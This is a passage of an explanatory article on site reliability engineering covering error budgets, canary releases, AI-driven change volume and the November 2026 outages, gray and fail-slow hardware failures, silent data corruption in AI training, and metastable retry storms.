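A budget of zero makes more sense as a design rule than as a prediction, since Google's argument that parts sometimes fail together applies to privacy controls too. Under this rule, developers may not accept more of these losses in exchange for faster releases. Engineers can't set a burn-rate alert for a zero budget, because the formula divides by one minus the objective, which is zero when the objective is 100%. The first loss would then be the first warning, so engineers need ways to find dangerous conditions before any loss occurs, such as STPA, a method of hazard analysis. *Site Reliability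 Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), Google's main text on the subject, now includes a chapter on safety engineering.

The harder problem is deciding which losses should have a budget of zero. Google lists durability, the share of stored records that users can still read, among the ordinary indicators for storage systems. Any durability objective below 100% allows some records to become unreadable, which is hard to reconcile with a budget of zero for data loss. A company could reserve the zero budget for losses it can't reverse, but it would still have to decide which losses those are.

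### Whether budgets improve results

Most of the evidence comes from surveys by DORA, a research group at Google that studies software teams. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (2021) asked about five SRE practices, including using error budgets to set priorities. Teams that excelled at these practices were 1.4 times more likely to report better software delivery and operations, and 1.8 times more likely to report better business results. DORA concluded that SRE "drives" success.

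The survey doesn't establish that error budgets caused the result. DORA combined the five practices, so automation or emergency drills could explain all of it. Successful teams may also have more time to adopt such practices, and the respondents judged both their own methods and their own results.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* (2022) found that SRE practices did not predict better reliability among teams that used few of them, but strongly predicted it beyond a certain level of adoption. Stanke (2023), in *Reliability and SRE in the 2022 State of DevOps Report*, interprets this to mean that a team's reliability is likely to get worse before it improves. That may be right, but the survey compared different teams and did not follow any team through the change. Many teams with little adoption could have taken up SRE because their services were already failing.

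DORA also found that faster delivery predicted an organization's success only when its services were reliable, and called this consistent with error budgets. The finding supports the premise that releasing more features into an unreliable service gains little, but it doesn't test whether stopping releases makes the service reliable again. In the 2022 data, however, the group of teams with the best organizational performance had slow and unstable software delivery, which DORA thought could well be due to chance.

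Many teams have objectives without the rest of the method. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, surveyed 572 professionals, 46% of whom used objectives. Of those, 90% took some action after missing one, but only 12% reviewed their objectives because they had exceeded an error budget. Another 12% had set their strictest objective at 100%, which leaves no budget to manage. Use still seems limited, since only about a quarter of teams in *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), a survey by the monitoring vendor Catchpoint, used objectives or budgets to detect or limit slowdowns.

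A more convincing study would follow similar services before and after some of their teams began to stop releases when the error budget ran out. It would have to run for years to capture the rare, large outages that Hochstein worries about.

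## Releasing changes that can be withdrawn

Error budgets hold back releases because changes trigger most outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to *The Site Reliability Workbook*, draws on thousands of the company's outage reviews from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, new configuration 31%, changes in users' behavior 9%, and hardware 2%. Program and configuration changes together account for 68%, close to the 70% that Sloss gave without data.

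The figures are old and cover only the eight most common triggers. They also don't measure the risk of a single change, since Google makes a great many and most do no harm. A trigger isn't the whole explanation either, because a release can expose a flaw that has been in the system for years. No team can stop making changes, since bug fixes and security patches are changes too, so engineers try to notice a bad change early and withdraw it quickly.

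### From test to full release

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual release procedure. Software builds the program from its source code, runs automated tests on it and installs it. Each release should contain few changes, so that engineers can withdraw a faulty one easily. Some defects will get past the tests, because a test environment is never identical to the live one and nobody can test every situation.

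Engineers start with a canary release, in which they give the new version a small share of live traffic and compare it with the control group, the servers still running the old version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests. If engineers released it everywhere, the whole service would fail 20% of requests. With 5% of the traffic, it raises the service's failure rate by only one percentage point (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). That increase is easy to miss on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to record errors separately for each version.

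The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. If a team replaces every server on Monday and compares the results with the weekend's, it can't tell whether a difference came from the release or from the start of the working week.

If the canary does much worse than the control group, the release software rolls the change back, returning traffic to the old version. If the two look similar, the release widens in stages, perhaps to 10% of traffic, then to one whole region, then to the other regions one by one. If a fault appears late, healthy regions can still take over the traffic. Google suggests checking the first stage only for obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding subtler measurements as the canary grows.

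Developers can also install a new feature without turning it on by putting it behind a feature flag, a setting that controls which users get it. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes setting a flag to 1%, waiting, checking the measurements and deciding whether to go further. Switching the flag off withdraws the feature and leaves the rest of the release in place. Blue/green deployment instead keeps two complete copies of the service and moves traffic from one to the other. Rollback takes one routing change, but the team pays for twice the machines.

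### How long a canary has to run

Suppose a service receives 2.5 million requests a day, spread evenly, and normally fails 0.1% of them. A canary with 1% of the traffic handles 25,000 requests a day and should return about 25 errors. If the new version doubles the error rate, it will return about 50. Random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, here 5, so 50 errors is far outside the normal range. An alarm set at 38 errors would catch about 97% of such faulty releases and would go off for fewer than 1% of healthy ones.

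After one hour, the canary has handled only about 1,040 requests. A healthy version should have returned about one error and the faulty version about two. But a healthy version will return two or more errors in 28% of hours, so two errors are weak evidence of a fault. If the team sets the alarm at four errors, false alarms fall to 2%, but the canary catches only 16% of releases with this fault. Severe faults show up much sooner, since a version that fails every request would return about 17 errors a minute.

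A larger canary lets engineers evaluate a new version sooner. With 10% of the traffic, it handles 25,000 requests in 2.4 hours. Users see no more errors from a mild fault, because the same 25,000 requests produce the same 25 additional errors. But a severe fault causes ten times as many failures. If engineers need ten minutes to detect and withdraw a version that fails every request, about 1,700 requests fail instead of 170.

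Frequent releases make the choice harder. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team that releases 20 times a day therefore has 72 minutes for each canary. To send 25,000 requests through each canary in that time, the team would have to give every new version 20% of its traffic. Otherwise it must release less often or accept missing many mild faults.

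Adding measurements can make a canary worse. If a team checks twelve independent measurements, and each gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy releases, about 11% of healthy releases will set off at least one alarm. Google recommends at most a dozen measurements, since engineers start to ignore or disable a canary that is often wrong. *You’re already running canary servers*, a post on a personal blog, recommends a simpler test, which a release passes by handling 50,000 requests without a server error. Passing gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.006%. But the test only suits services that almost never return errors. In the example above, even a healthy version would return about 50 errors in 50,000 requests.

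### How staged releases fail

Teams may treat configuration and data as safer than code and skip the stages, sending these changes everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with a faulty update to its security software. Staging only the code doesn't prevent such failures. Before the Google Cloud outage in which a missing value crashed a program, engineers had released the new code region by region, but the faulty part didn't run until a certain kind of policy data arrived, and that data reached every region within seconds.

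Other defects appear only under full load. Suppose a new version makes twice as many database queries per request, and the database is running at 60% of its capacity. A 1% canary raises that to only 60.6%, which nobody will notice, but the database reaches its limit once about two thirds of the traffic has moved to the new version. Even then, comparing the canary with the control group may not help, because both use the same database and slow down together. Google therefore also checks the canary against fixed targets, such as the service's objectives. A canary that runs only at a quiet time of day is even less likely to reveal such a defect.

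Engineers can test for load problems by sending artificial traffic, or by copying live requests to the new version and discarding its responses. But artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real credit cards. Copied requests can make the new version look faster than it is if it shares a cache with the live service, because the live service has already cached the results.

A canary also requires the old and new versions to work side by side. If the new version saves customer records in a format that the old one can't read, a customer whose first request goes to the canary may get an error when the second goes to the control group. Rollback fails for the same reason. Engineers usually split the change into several releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once it is running everywhere, a second release starts writing the new format, and engineers can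 still return to the first. They remove support for the old format only after converting the remaining records.

### More changes from AI

AI has greatly increased the number of changes that pass through this process. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response. DX, which sells measurement tools to software teams, reports in its 2026 benchmarks, *AI in engineering*, that AI now writes more than half of the code that developers merge into their products.

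DORA's surveys have linked AI to less stable releases. The analyst firm RedMonk explains in a 2025 post that DORA measures instability by the share of releases that fail and the share that are unplanned and made only to fix a problem in the live service. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered, according to a summary by the software vendor Encore. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). By then AI users were delivering more software, but their releases were still less stable.

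DORA's explanation is that AI amplifies whatever a team already does. Viktor Farcic gives a plausible mechanism in the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). An AI agent adding a feature reads the existing code and imitates it, so a project full of flaky tests gets more flaky tests. DX's figures also suggest that the effect differs between companies. DX found that the share of failed changes had become more volatile, rising or falling by three percentage points at many organizations, against an industry benchmark of 4%.

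*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, puts the rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) at 242% and the rise in monthly incidents at nearly 60%. If both figures came from the same data, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet the post also reports that teams are completing more work. The figures probably come from different samples or ways of averaging, so neither is a good estimate of how much riskier AI-written code is.

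The same post reports a much smaller shift in DORA's financial model, where the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If the number of changes also doubles, a team that made 100 changes a month and had 5 failures would make 200 and have 12. Most of the increase comes from the number of changes, since 200 changes at the old rate would produce 10 failures. To stay within the same error budget, the team would have to cut the harm from each failure by more than half, with smaller canaries or faster rollbacks.

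These figures support putting more effort into the release process, though they don't link any outage to a particular change that an AI wrote, or show that a person would have avoided the mistake. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens, which rents kitchens to delivery restaurants, go through a canary. The company had not seen its code get worse, which they credit to careful human review, but they expect canaries to matter more as AI writes more of the code. Reviewers may not keep up. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes teams already under pressure from the volume of code they have to check.

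### The outages of November 2026

AI can also lead to outages by finding security flaws that people then rush to fix. In mid-November 2026, several large American organizations had outages within a week, and officials partly blamed the rush to install patches. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said botched patches were linked to the outages at the National Security Agency and at banks (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

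The proposed mechanism is reasonable. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. But this explains only how patches could cause outages in general. Microsoft also bundles many fixes into each update, so the 1,200 fixes shipped in far fewer than 1,200 releases.

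In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected what was publicly known about nine of the incidents. He found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching in only one, at the NSA.

| Organization | Date | Reported trigger or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | Two software bugs |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | New router |
| Workday | 13 November | Recovery site wrote to live databases |
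| Anthropic | 13 November | No details |
| United Airlines | 16 November | No details |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug in on-premise hardware systems |
| NSA | 17 November | Patch for PHP |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | No details |

The NSA case fits the claim well. In October, *PHP problems* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had helped researchers discover the flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA urged others to install the patches. In November, its internal network had three days of disruption because some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected", as Clayton said in an interview quoted in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). AI reportedly helped find the flaw, but neither account suggests that it wrote the patch.

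The claim that security patches caused the outages is plausible but unconfirmed for the banks. Bank executives reportedly told Congress that patches were to blame, while JPMorgan's public statement mentioned only a software bug. Both accounts could be true, since a patch can introduce or expose a bug. The FAA's outage does not fit the claim, because it followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Apple's "internal update" could have been a security patch or something else.

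In a more careful statement, Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes". This is easier to defend, but it would be true of many ordinary weeks. At Google's historical rate, about six of any nine outages would follow a new program or configuration. To show that AI-driven patching made things worse, investigators would need to know which change set off each outage, and whether patches now cause more outages than they did a year ago.

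Running a canary for a day also gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw that a security patch would fix. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that The Straits Times reported. Most patches could therefore probably go through the normal stages, though nobody knows beforehand which flaws attackers will use. Even an urgent patch can go to a few representative machines first. A short canary would often reveal within minutes that a system won't restart, which is among the easiest faults to detect. However, rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerability along with the old version.

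## Detecting failures that health checks miss

A machine that won't restart fails the load balancer's health checks and quickly stops receiving traffic. Other faults leave a machine running and apparently healthy. Spare machines are little help against these faults because, as *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) points out, redundancy protects a service only when something detects the fault.

### When users and monitors disagree

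Peng Huang and colleagues called such faults gray failures in a 2017 paper about Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Gray failure* (2017), a review of the paper, quotes their examples, which include severe slowness, random loss of network packets and shortage of memory. In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) argue that the key feature is differential observability, meaning that a component's users experience a problem that the system's failure detectors may not detect. A user can be a person or another program, such as a web server that queries a database.

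There are four possible combinations:

| | Users have no trouble | Users have trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports no fault** | Healthy: a server answers both its health checks and its requests | Gray failure: test requests inside a data centre succeed while an overloaded firewall blocks customers |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Masked fault: a server dies, but its replicas have enough capacity to take over | Visible failure: the only copy of a database crashes and every query fails |

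The firewall example comes from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020). A component can also move from one state to another. A program that slowly leaks memory is healthy at first, then responds slowly to users while still passing its health checks. The monitor detects the failure only when the program crashes.

Health checks miss some failures because they usually send a small, fixed request, which can succeed on a server that is failing real requests. A load balancer that favors the least busy server may then make the failure worse, because a faulty server that rejects every request immediately looks idle and so receives more traffic.

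### Hardware that slows down

A fail-slow fault leaves a component working correctly but far below its normal speed. In *Fail-Slow at Scale*, Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues collected 114 reports of such faults from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories, covering incidents from 2000 to 2018. Engineers wrote free-text reports about incidents they remembered because the effects had been severe. Each institution reported a given cause only once, however often it had occurred. The study therefore shows that disks, memory, network equipment and processors can all fail this way, but not how often they do.

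A fault in one part often slowed down a different part. In one machine, a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. In another, a power supply died and the backup delivered too little power, so the processors ran at half speed. Error correction can also slow hardware. Memory chips repair flipped bits automatically, but each repair takes a little time, so when most reads need one, the memory becomes very slow even though the data is still correct. Gunawi and colleagues therefore want devices to raise an alarm when they start masking errors frequently.

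One slow part can also hold up healthy machines. A network card that had dropped from 1 gigabit to 1 kilobit per second slowed a whole cluster of 100 machines. Jobs that needed data from the affected machine kept their places on healthy machines while they waited, until new jobs had nowhere to run. In an experiment on this effect, the output of a 30-machine cluster fell within four hours from 170 jobs an hour to one.

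Engineers found only 1% of the faults within minutes. They took hours to find 10%, days to find 11%, weeks to find 18% and months to find 23%. The detection time for the other 37% is unknown. About two thirds of the cases with known times took weeks or months. These figures probably overstate the typical delay, since engineers are more likely to remember the hard cases. In one case, a manufacturer spent months trying to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level laboratory and failed because the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

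### Processors that give wrong answers

In silent data corruption, hardware computes a wrong result and reports no error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files were disappearing from a database. Before unpacking a compressed file, a program calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, processor core 59 calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0, when the right answer is 156. The program therefore skipped files that had contents. The same core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, and the machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

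Facebook's tests found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, or very roughly one per thousand. Google's figure is similar, "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines", according to a passage quoted in SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls cores that develop such faults "mercurial". One of Google's cores encrypted data wrongly but made the matching error when it decrypted, so it recovered the original text. Any other core that decrypted the data produced gibberish. A test that encrypts and decrypts on the same core would pass despite the fault, so engineers have to check the result on different hardware.

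### Why averages hide slow machines

Suppose a search request goes to 100 machines, each of which holds part of the index, and can't finish until all of them have responded. Each machine normally takes 10 milliseconds but takes a second 1% of the time. The request is fast only if all 100 machines are fast, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of requests take a second. Yet a machine's average response time is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9 milliseconds, and its median is 10 milliseconds.

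If 99 of the machines are always fast and one is always slow, the average is still 19.9 milliseconds, but every request takes a second. Comparing the machines identifies the slow one immediately. Engineers need both measurements because in the earlier case all the machines behave alike, so comparing them would find nothing and only the record of slow requests would reveal the problem.

The 63% figure assumes that machines are slow at unrelated times. If they all slowed down together, for instance because they ran maintenance on the same schedule, only 1% of requests would be slow. With unrelated slowdowns, keeping slow requests to 1% would require each machine to be slow in only about one of every 10,000 responses.

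### Finding and removing a faulty machine

Engineers start by measuring from the client's side, as they do for service level objectives, but record the results separately for each machine, including its slowest responses.

Next, engineers compare machines that do the same work, because a fixed limit on response time would be wrong whenever the workload changed. They have to compare the right quantity. For example, if two tasks on healthy machines both fetch data from a machine with a slow network card, they fall behind equally, and software that looks for one lagging task finds none. Comparing the individual transfers would show that every slow one came from the same machine.

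Components can also report on one another. Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a system that analyzes a program's code and turns any component into an observer of the others. If one server reports errors from a database, the fault may be in that server or in the network between them. If twenty servers in different places report errors from the same database, the database is the more likely cause.

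Finally, software takes the suspect server out of service, which uses up spare capacity. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 85 at its daily peak. The team might let the software remove up to five automatically and call an engineer before it removes more. If 30 servers look faulty at once, they probably share a cause, or the monitor is wrong. Removing them all would overload the other 70, and the overload can sustain itself. A removed server should also pass a realistic test before it returns. At one institution in the fail-slow study, software removed disks when their status was "bad" and put them back when it changed to "good". The repeated switching disrupted customers' virtual machines.

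### Slow machines in AI training

Companies train large AI models on thousands of accelerators. In each step, the accelerators compute their parts and exchange results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on 4,096 accelerators at the Chinese company Tencent lost 7% of its computing time to slowdowns. In another job, on about 4,000 accelerators, a few slow ones lengthened each step from 4 seconds to more than 200.

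*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites two studies of how often slowdowns affect large training jobs. In one, 59% of large jobs had fail-slow faults, and those jobs took 34.59% longer on average. In the other, slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all accelerator hours. Most of these slowdowns occurred because the software had divided the work unevenly or paused to free memory. Replacing a machine wouldn't help in those cases, so engineers also have to check whether a slow machine has more work to do than the others.

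Three of Tencent's cases show how detection can fail:

- Two machines had faulty internal links. Every step was equally slow, so a monitor that watched for changes in step time found nothing. Engineers located the fault by comparing how long the same communication took in different groups of machines.
- One accelerator took 1.9 times as long as its peers over part of its work. No alarm went off, because images of different sizes normally caused differences of two to three times, and because every accelerator waited for the slow one and so finished at the same time. An engineer noticed it on a chart.
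- A monitor reported that a network port was down, and the operations team scheduled a network repair. But the slow operations involved no communication at all, and training recovered once engineers replaced the machines.

Amazon's system takes more care over removal. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe "grey nodes", machines that pass the usual health checks but run slowly under real work. Some had overheated. In one comparison, a chip at 77°C ran at 1.38 gigahertz, while one at 50°C ran at 1.93. Others had lost a network adapter, and the communication software had silently sent their traffic through a neighboring one. Guard flags a machine only when several measurements, such as temperature, power and network errors, differ from its peers' for some time. What happens next depends on the harm:

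- If training hasn't slowed, the machine keeps working under closer observation.
- If training has slowed by about 10%, Guard waits until the job next saves its progress.
- If training has slowed by 20% or more, Guard restarts the job immediately with a replacement.

The machine then runs test workloads for an hour or two before it can return. This second test matters because Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines in a sample and missed 7.8% of slow ones. If the same rates held in a cluster of 1,000 machines with ten slow ones, Guard would catch about nine of the slow machines but also flag about 123 healthy ones, so more than nine in ten flagged machines would be healthy.

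After Amazon's engineers introduced Guard, the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%, and the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10 seconds. They compared their own cluster before and after the change, so other improvements may account for part of the gain.

### Silent corruption in AI training

A wrong calculation is harder to notice than a slow one when training a language model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The effects varied widely, and three of the machines made no errors in one of the experiments. When the researchers corrected the model after every step, the errors changed the update computed in a single step by at most about 5%. Without this correction, the model's weights drifted away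 from the correct ones during pretraining, but its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed close to normal, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the problem. In later fine-tuning, however, the loss jumped suddenly on some machines, and in some cases the errors ruined the model.

Ma and colleagues also cite earlier reports from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two for Gemini. Meta (2025) puts the rate of such faults at about one per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 faulty accelerators in the Llama 3 cluster. Some may have been found by tests and removed before training, and others may never have been detected.

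Meta looks for such faults in three ways. During maintenance, it runs dedicated tests that cover all its machines every 45 to 60 days. It also runs shorter tests alongside normal work, which cover all the machines within days. The third method looks for patterns in application errors instead of running tests. Meta reports that this method outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google checked for corrupted calculations while training the model. Software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the intermediate results from each chip. It repeated 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. A false alarm wasted only one repeated step, so Google could tolerate far more of them than if it had removed a machine each time. It found faulty chips within minutes, whereas this could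 take many hours in earlier runs. Repeating a step works well for intermittent faults, but a fault like core 59's, which gives the same wrong answer every time, would show up only if a different chip did the calculation.

Artificial faults make it easier to measure how much corruption such checks miss. *TrainSDC* (2026) corrupted calculations in two small models and detected 71% of the faults in one and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps. It detected just over 40% when only ten numbers were wrong. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also used artificial faults and found that recomputing the latest step limited the damage. Ma and colleagues warn that real faults may behave differently.

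### Faulty hardware that serves users

Less data has been published on how often faulty hardware affects models already in use. According to *LatencyPrism* (2026), slowness is harder to measure in these models because one answer takes hundreds of runs of the model, and average response times hide a stall in the middle. Suppose a chatbot writes 500 tokens at 20 milliseconds each and freezes once for two seconds. The user notices the freeze, but the average rises only to 24 milliseconds per token. Engineers can record the longest gap between tokens instead. They should also compare requests of similar length, since long inputs normally take more time.

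*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real incidents, recommends restarting machines that fail their health probes and automatically moving traffic away from them. It also found gaps in detection for models with little traffic, where a faulty machine may serve only a few requests before anyone checks it.

A chip that calculates wrongly can affect thousands of users, and Meta warns that its errors can bypass privacy rules. Operators could send every replica the same test question and compare the numbers each one computes with a known result. Ma and colleagues confirmed that their healthy machines produced identical results when the software fixed the order of the calculations. A live service usually processes many users' requests together, which can change that order and slightly alter the numbers, so the test would need a separate mode that fixes the order. The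 test would also miss any loss of answer quality caused by the weights, which all replicas share.

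## Stopping overload that sustains itself

If software removes too many suspect servers at once, it can bring down the healthy ones. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second, and each can handle 110. If one drops out, the other nine receive about 111 each and one of them crashes. The remaining eight then receive 125 each, and soon they all crash. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads others until they fail too.

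Repairing the first server doesn't end the outage, because that server comes back alone, receives all 1,000 requests a second and crashes again. The failure spread by cascading from server to server, and it is now also metastable, meaning that it sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named metastable failures in 2021, and Lexiang Huang and colleagues surveyed real cases in 2022. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the resulting classification, which has four classes because the trigger can either add load or reduce capacity, and so can the feedback that sustains the failure. With the ten servers, both reduce capacity. In the retry storm, the most studied kind, the feedback adds load.

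### How retries keep a service down

A program that gets no answer within a set time, called the timeout, usually sends its request again. Retrying works well against brief, random faults because, as with a spare server, the second attempt is unlikely to fail too.

Retries do harm when a service is failing because it is overloaded. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Its clients wait one second for an answer and then retry up to three times. The service stalls for ten seconds, and thousands of requests pile up. When it recovers, it processes them in order, but the clients that sent them have already timed out and retried. Each new request now leads to four attempts, so the load reaches 4 × 700 = 2,800 a second. The service completes 1,000 of these every second, but all of them too late to prevent a retry, so the load stays at 2,800 even after the stall is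 over.

The service can recover only if new requests fall below 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 a second, even though it easily handled 700 a second before the stall.

This arithmetic assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate, that every attempt fails while the service is overloaded, and that a late answer takes as much work as a useful one. It also ignores people who reload the page, which adds load, and people who give up, which reduces it. The second assumption matters most. If the service could reject the excess attempts without doing any work and answer the other 1,000 each second in time, the backlog would shrink, because only 700 new requests arrive each second. The storm therefore depends on wasted work as well as on the number of retries. Engineers can prevent much of the waste by attaching a deadline to each request, so that the service discards requests whose clients have stopped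 waiting.

They can also cap retries. If clients may retry only 10% of their requests, the load peaks at 770 a second, which leaves 230 a second to clear the backlog. After a ten-second stall, about 7,700 attempts are waiting. Answers arrive in time again once fewer than 1,000 are left, which takes 6,700 ÷ 230, or about 29 seconds, and nobody has to intervene. The cap has almost no effect on an ordinary day, because if 1% of requests fail, clients can still retry them all. But the cap works only if the service has spare capacity. At 950 new requests a second, even capped retries would bring the load to 1,045, and the overload would continue.

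Retries also multiply when several layers of a system make them. If a web server, the login service it calls and the login service's database client each retry three times, a single click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Engineers therefore try to let only one layer retry.

A circuit breaker goes further and stops the calls altogether. It is client-side software that counts recent failures and, when there are too many, "opens" and returns an error at once without contacting the service. After perhaps 30 seconds it lets a trial request through, and if that succeeds, it closes and normal traffic resumes. Circuit breakers can also make a failure worse. Suppose a database is split into ten parts and one of them fails. A breaker that covers the whole database and opens at 5% errors would block calls to the nine healthy parts too.

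### Predicting a metastable failure

Engineers usually find out whether a service is vulnerable to this kind of overload by overloading a copy of it, and each test can take a day or more. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to decide which tests are worth running. In their main example, one server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds before retrying, up to three times. In a simulation, a surge to 20 requests a second lasted 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended.

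The server clears about 90 requests in 9 seconds, so once about 90 are waiting, a typical new request will time out. The paper's own estimates of this threshold range from 65 to 100 waiting requests.

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Each state consists of the number of requests in the server's queue and the number of failed requests waiting for a retry. An arrival adds one to the queue and a completed request removes one. Timeouts are harder to represent because they depend on how long each request has waited, which the state does not include. The researchers therefore adjust the model until it matches short simulations. In this example, they changed the timeout from 9 seconds to 10.54.

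For every state, an arrow shows the most likely direction of change in the model. The arrows lead back towards an empty queue when the queue is short, but towards longer queues and more retries past the turning point. Each drawing takes milliseconds to produce, so engineers can try many combinations of capacity, timeout and retry limit before they build anything. They can also calculate how long a full queue should take to return to its average length. This time rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. A team with this server could limit the queue to 60 requests, which take about six seconds to clear, and reject the rest immediately.

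Alvaro and colleagues also define metastability formally. Roughly, a group of states is metastable if the system settles into it quickly and is then very unlikely to leave for a long time. They prove that metastability is tied to the eigenvalues of the Markov chain that models the system, which determine how quickly the starting state stops affecting the system's behavior. A standard queue without retries has no metastable states. A full queue drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them and stays full if they arrive faster.

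These proofs apply to the model, which covers only servers, queues, timeouts and retries, and the researchers still check its predictions with simulations. The researchers, several of whom work at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, write that models with at most three servers have reproduced many metastable problems at a large cloud company in hours rather than weeks, but this is their own experience and not a controlled comparison.

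Their example also shows that the simple arithmetic can set the limit too low. By the rule of four attempts per request, their server would recover only if new requests fell below 2.5 a second, but in the simulation it recovered quickly at 8. Some answers must still have reached clients in time, so the limit of 250 in the earlier example is a worst case.

### Designing the feedback out

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that research on metastable failures has focused on symptoms, such as slow responses, and neglected their causes. They use the term "metastable fault" for the flaw in a system's structure that makes such a failure possible. In a system with this fault, each component recovers from a disturbance in a sensible way, but its recovery disturbs another component. The fault becomes a failure when the scheduler, the software that decides which work to do next, keeps choosing the work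 that causes the disturbance.

In their version of the retry storm, a server can process 35 messages in each time step and receives 30 new requests. Clients retry every four steps until they get an answer. Once more than 35 × 4 = 140 messages are waiting, each new request waits longer than four steps and produces at least one retry. The server then receives at least 60 messages a step and wastes much of its capacity on requests it has already answered. The retry storm doesn't fit neatly into one of the four classes, because retries both add load and reduce useful capacity.

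The usual remedy is to turn away users. Two others work in this model. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff), but this delays some answers. Alternatively, the server can keep new requests and retries in separate queues and handle the new requests first. New requests need only 30 of the server's 35 units of capacity, so it can always keep up with them and use the other five to clear the backlog.

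The second remedy is an example of a general method for proving that a design will recover. The designer first specifies an adversary, meaning the set of shocks the system has to survive. The design must then follow two rules:

- It postpones disturbing actions, such as handling retries, until the other actions have made the whole system stable.
- After that, it takes disturbing actions only tentatively, so that they can't destabilize the system again.

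If the proof succeeds, the system will recover from any shock that this adversary can cause, including shocks that exploit faults nobody has found, but it may not recover from other shocks.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied the method to an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. The program that managed the platform's servers made the number of active servers swing up and down, which didn't look like an overload. They designed a replacement program and proved that it would recover. In another case, involving a cache, they could simply remove the fault. They call their work a modest first step because production systems are far larger and have such faults hidden at every level.

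### Bringing a service back

To end a metastable failure, operators have to break the feedback loop, because it continues even after the trigger is repaired. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, published incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic measures worked, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication between its parts. In the retry example, operators could admit fewer than 250 new requests a second. They could also briefly block all traffic and empty the queue, which loses little because nobody is still waiting for answers to the queued requests. They should block traffic before it reaches the overloaded servers, such as at the load balancer, because the servers would have to do some work to reject each request.

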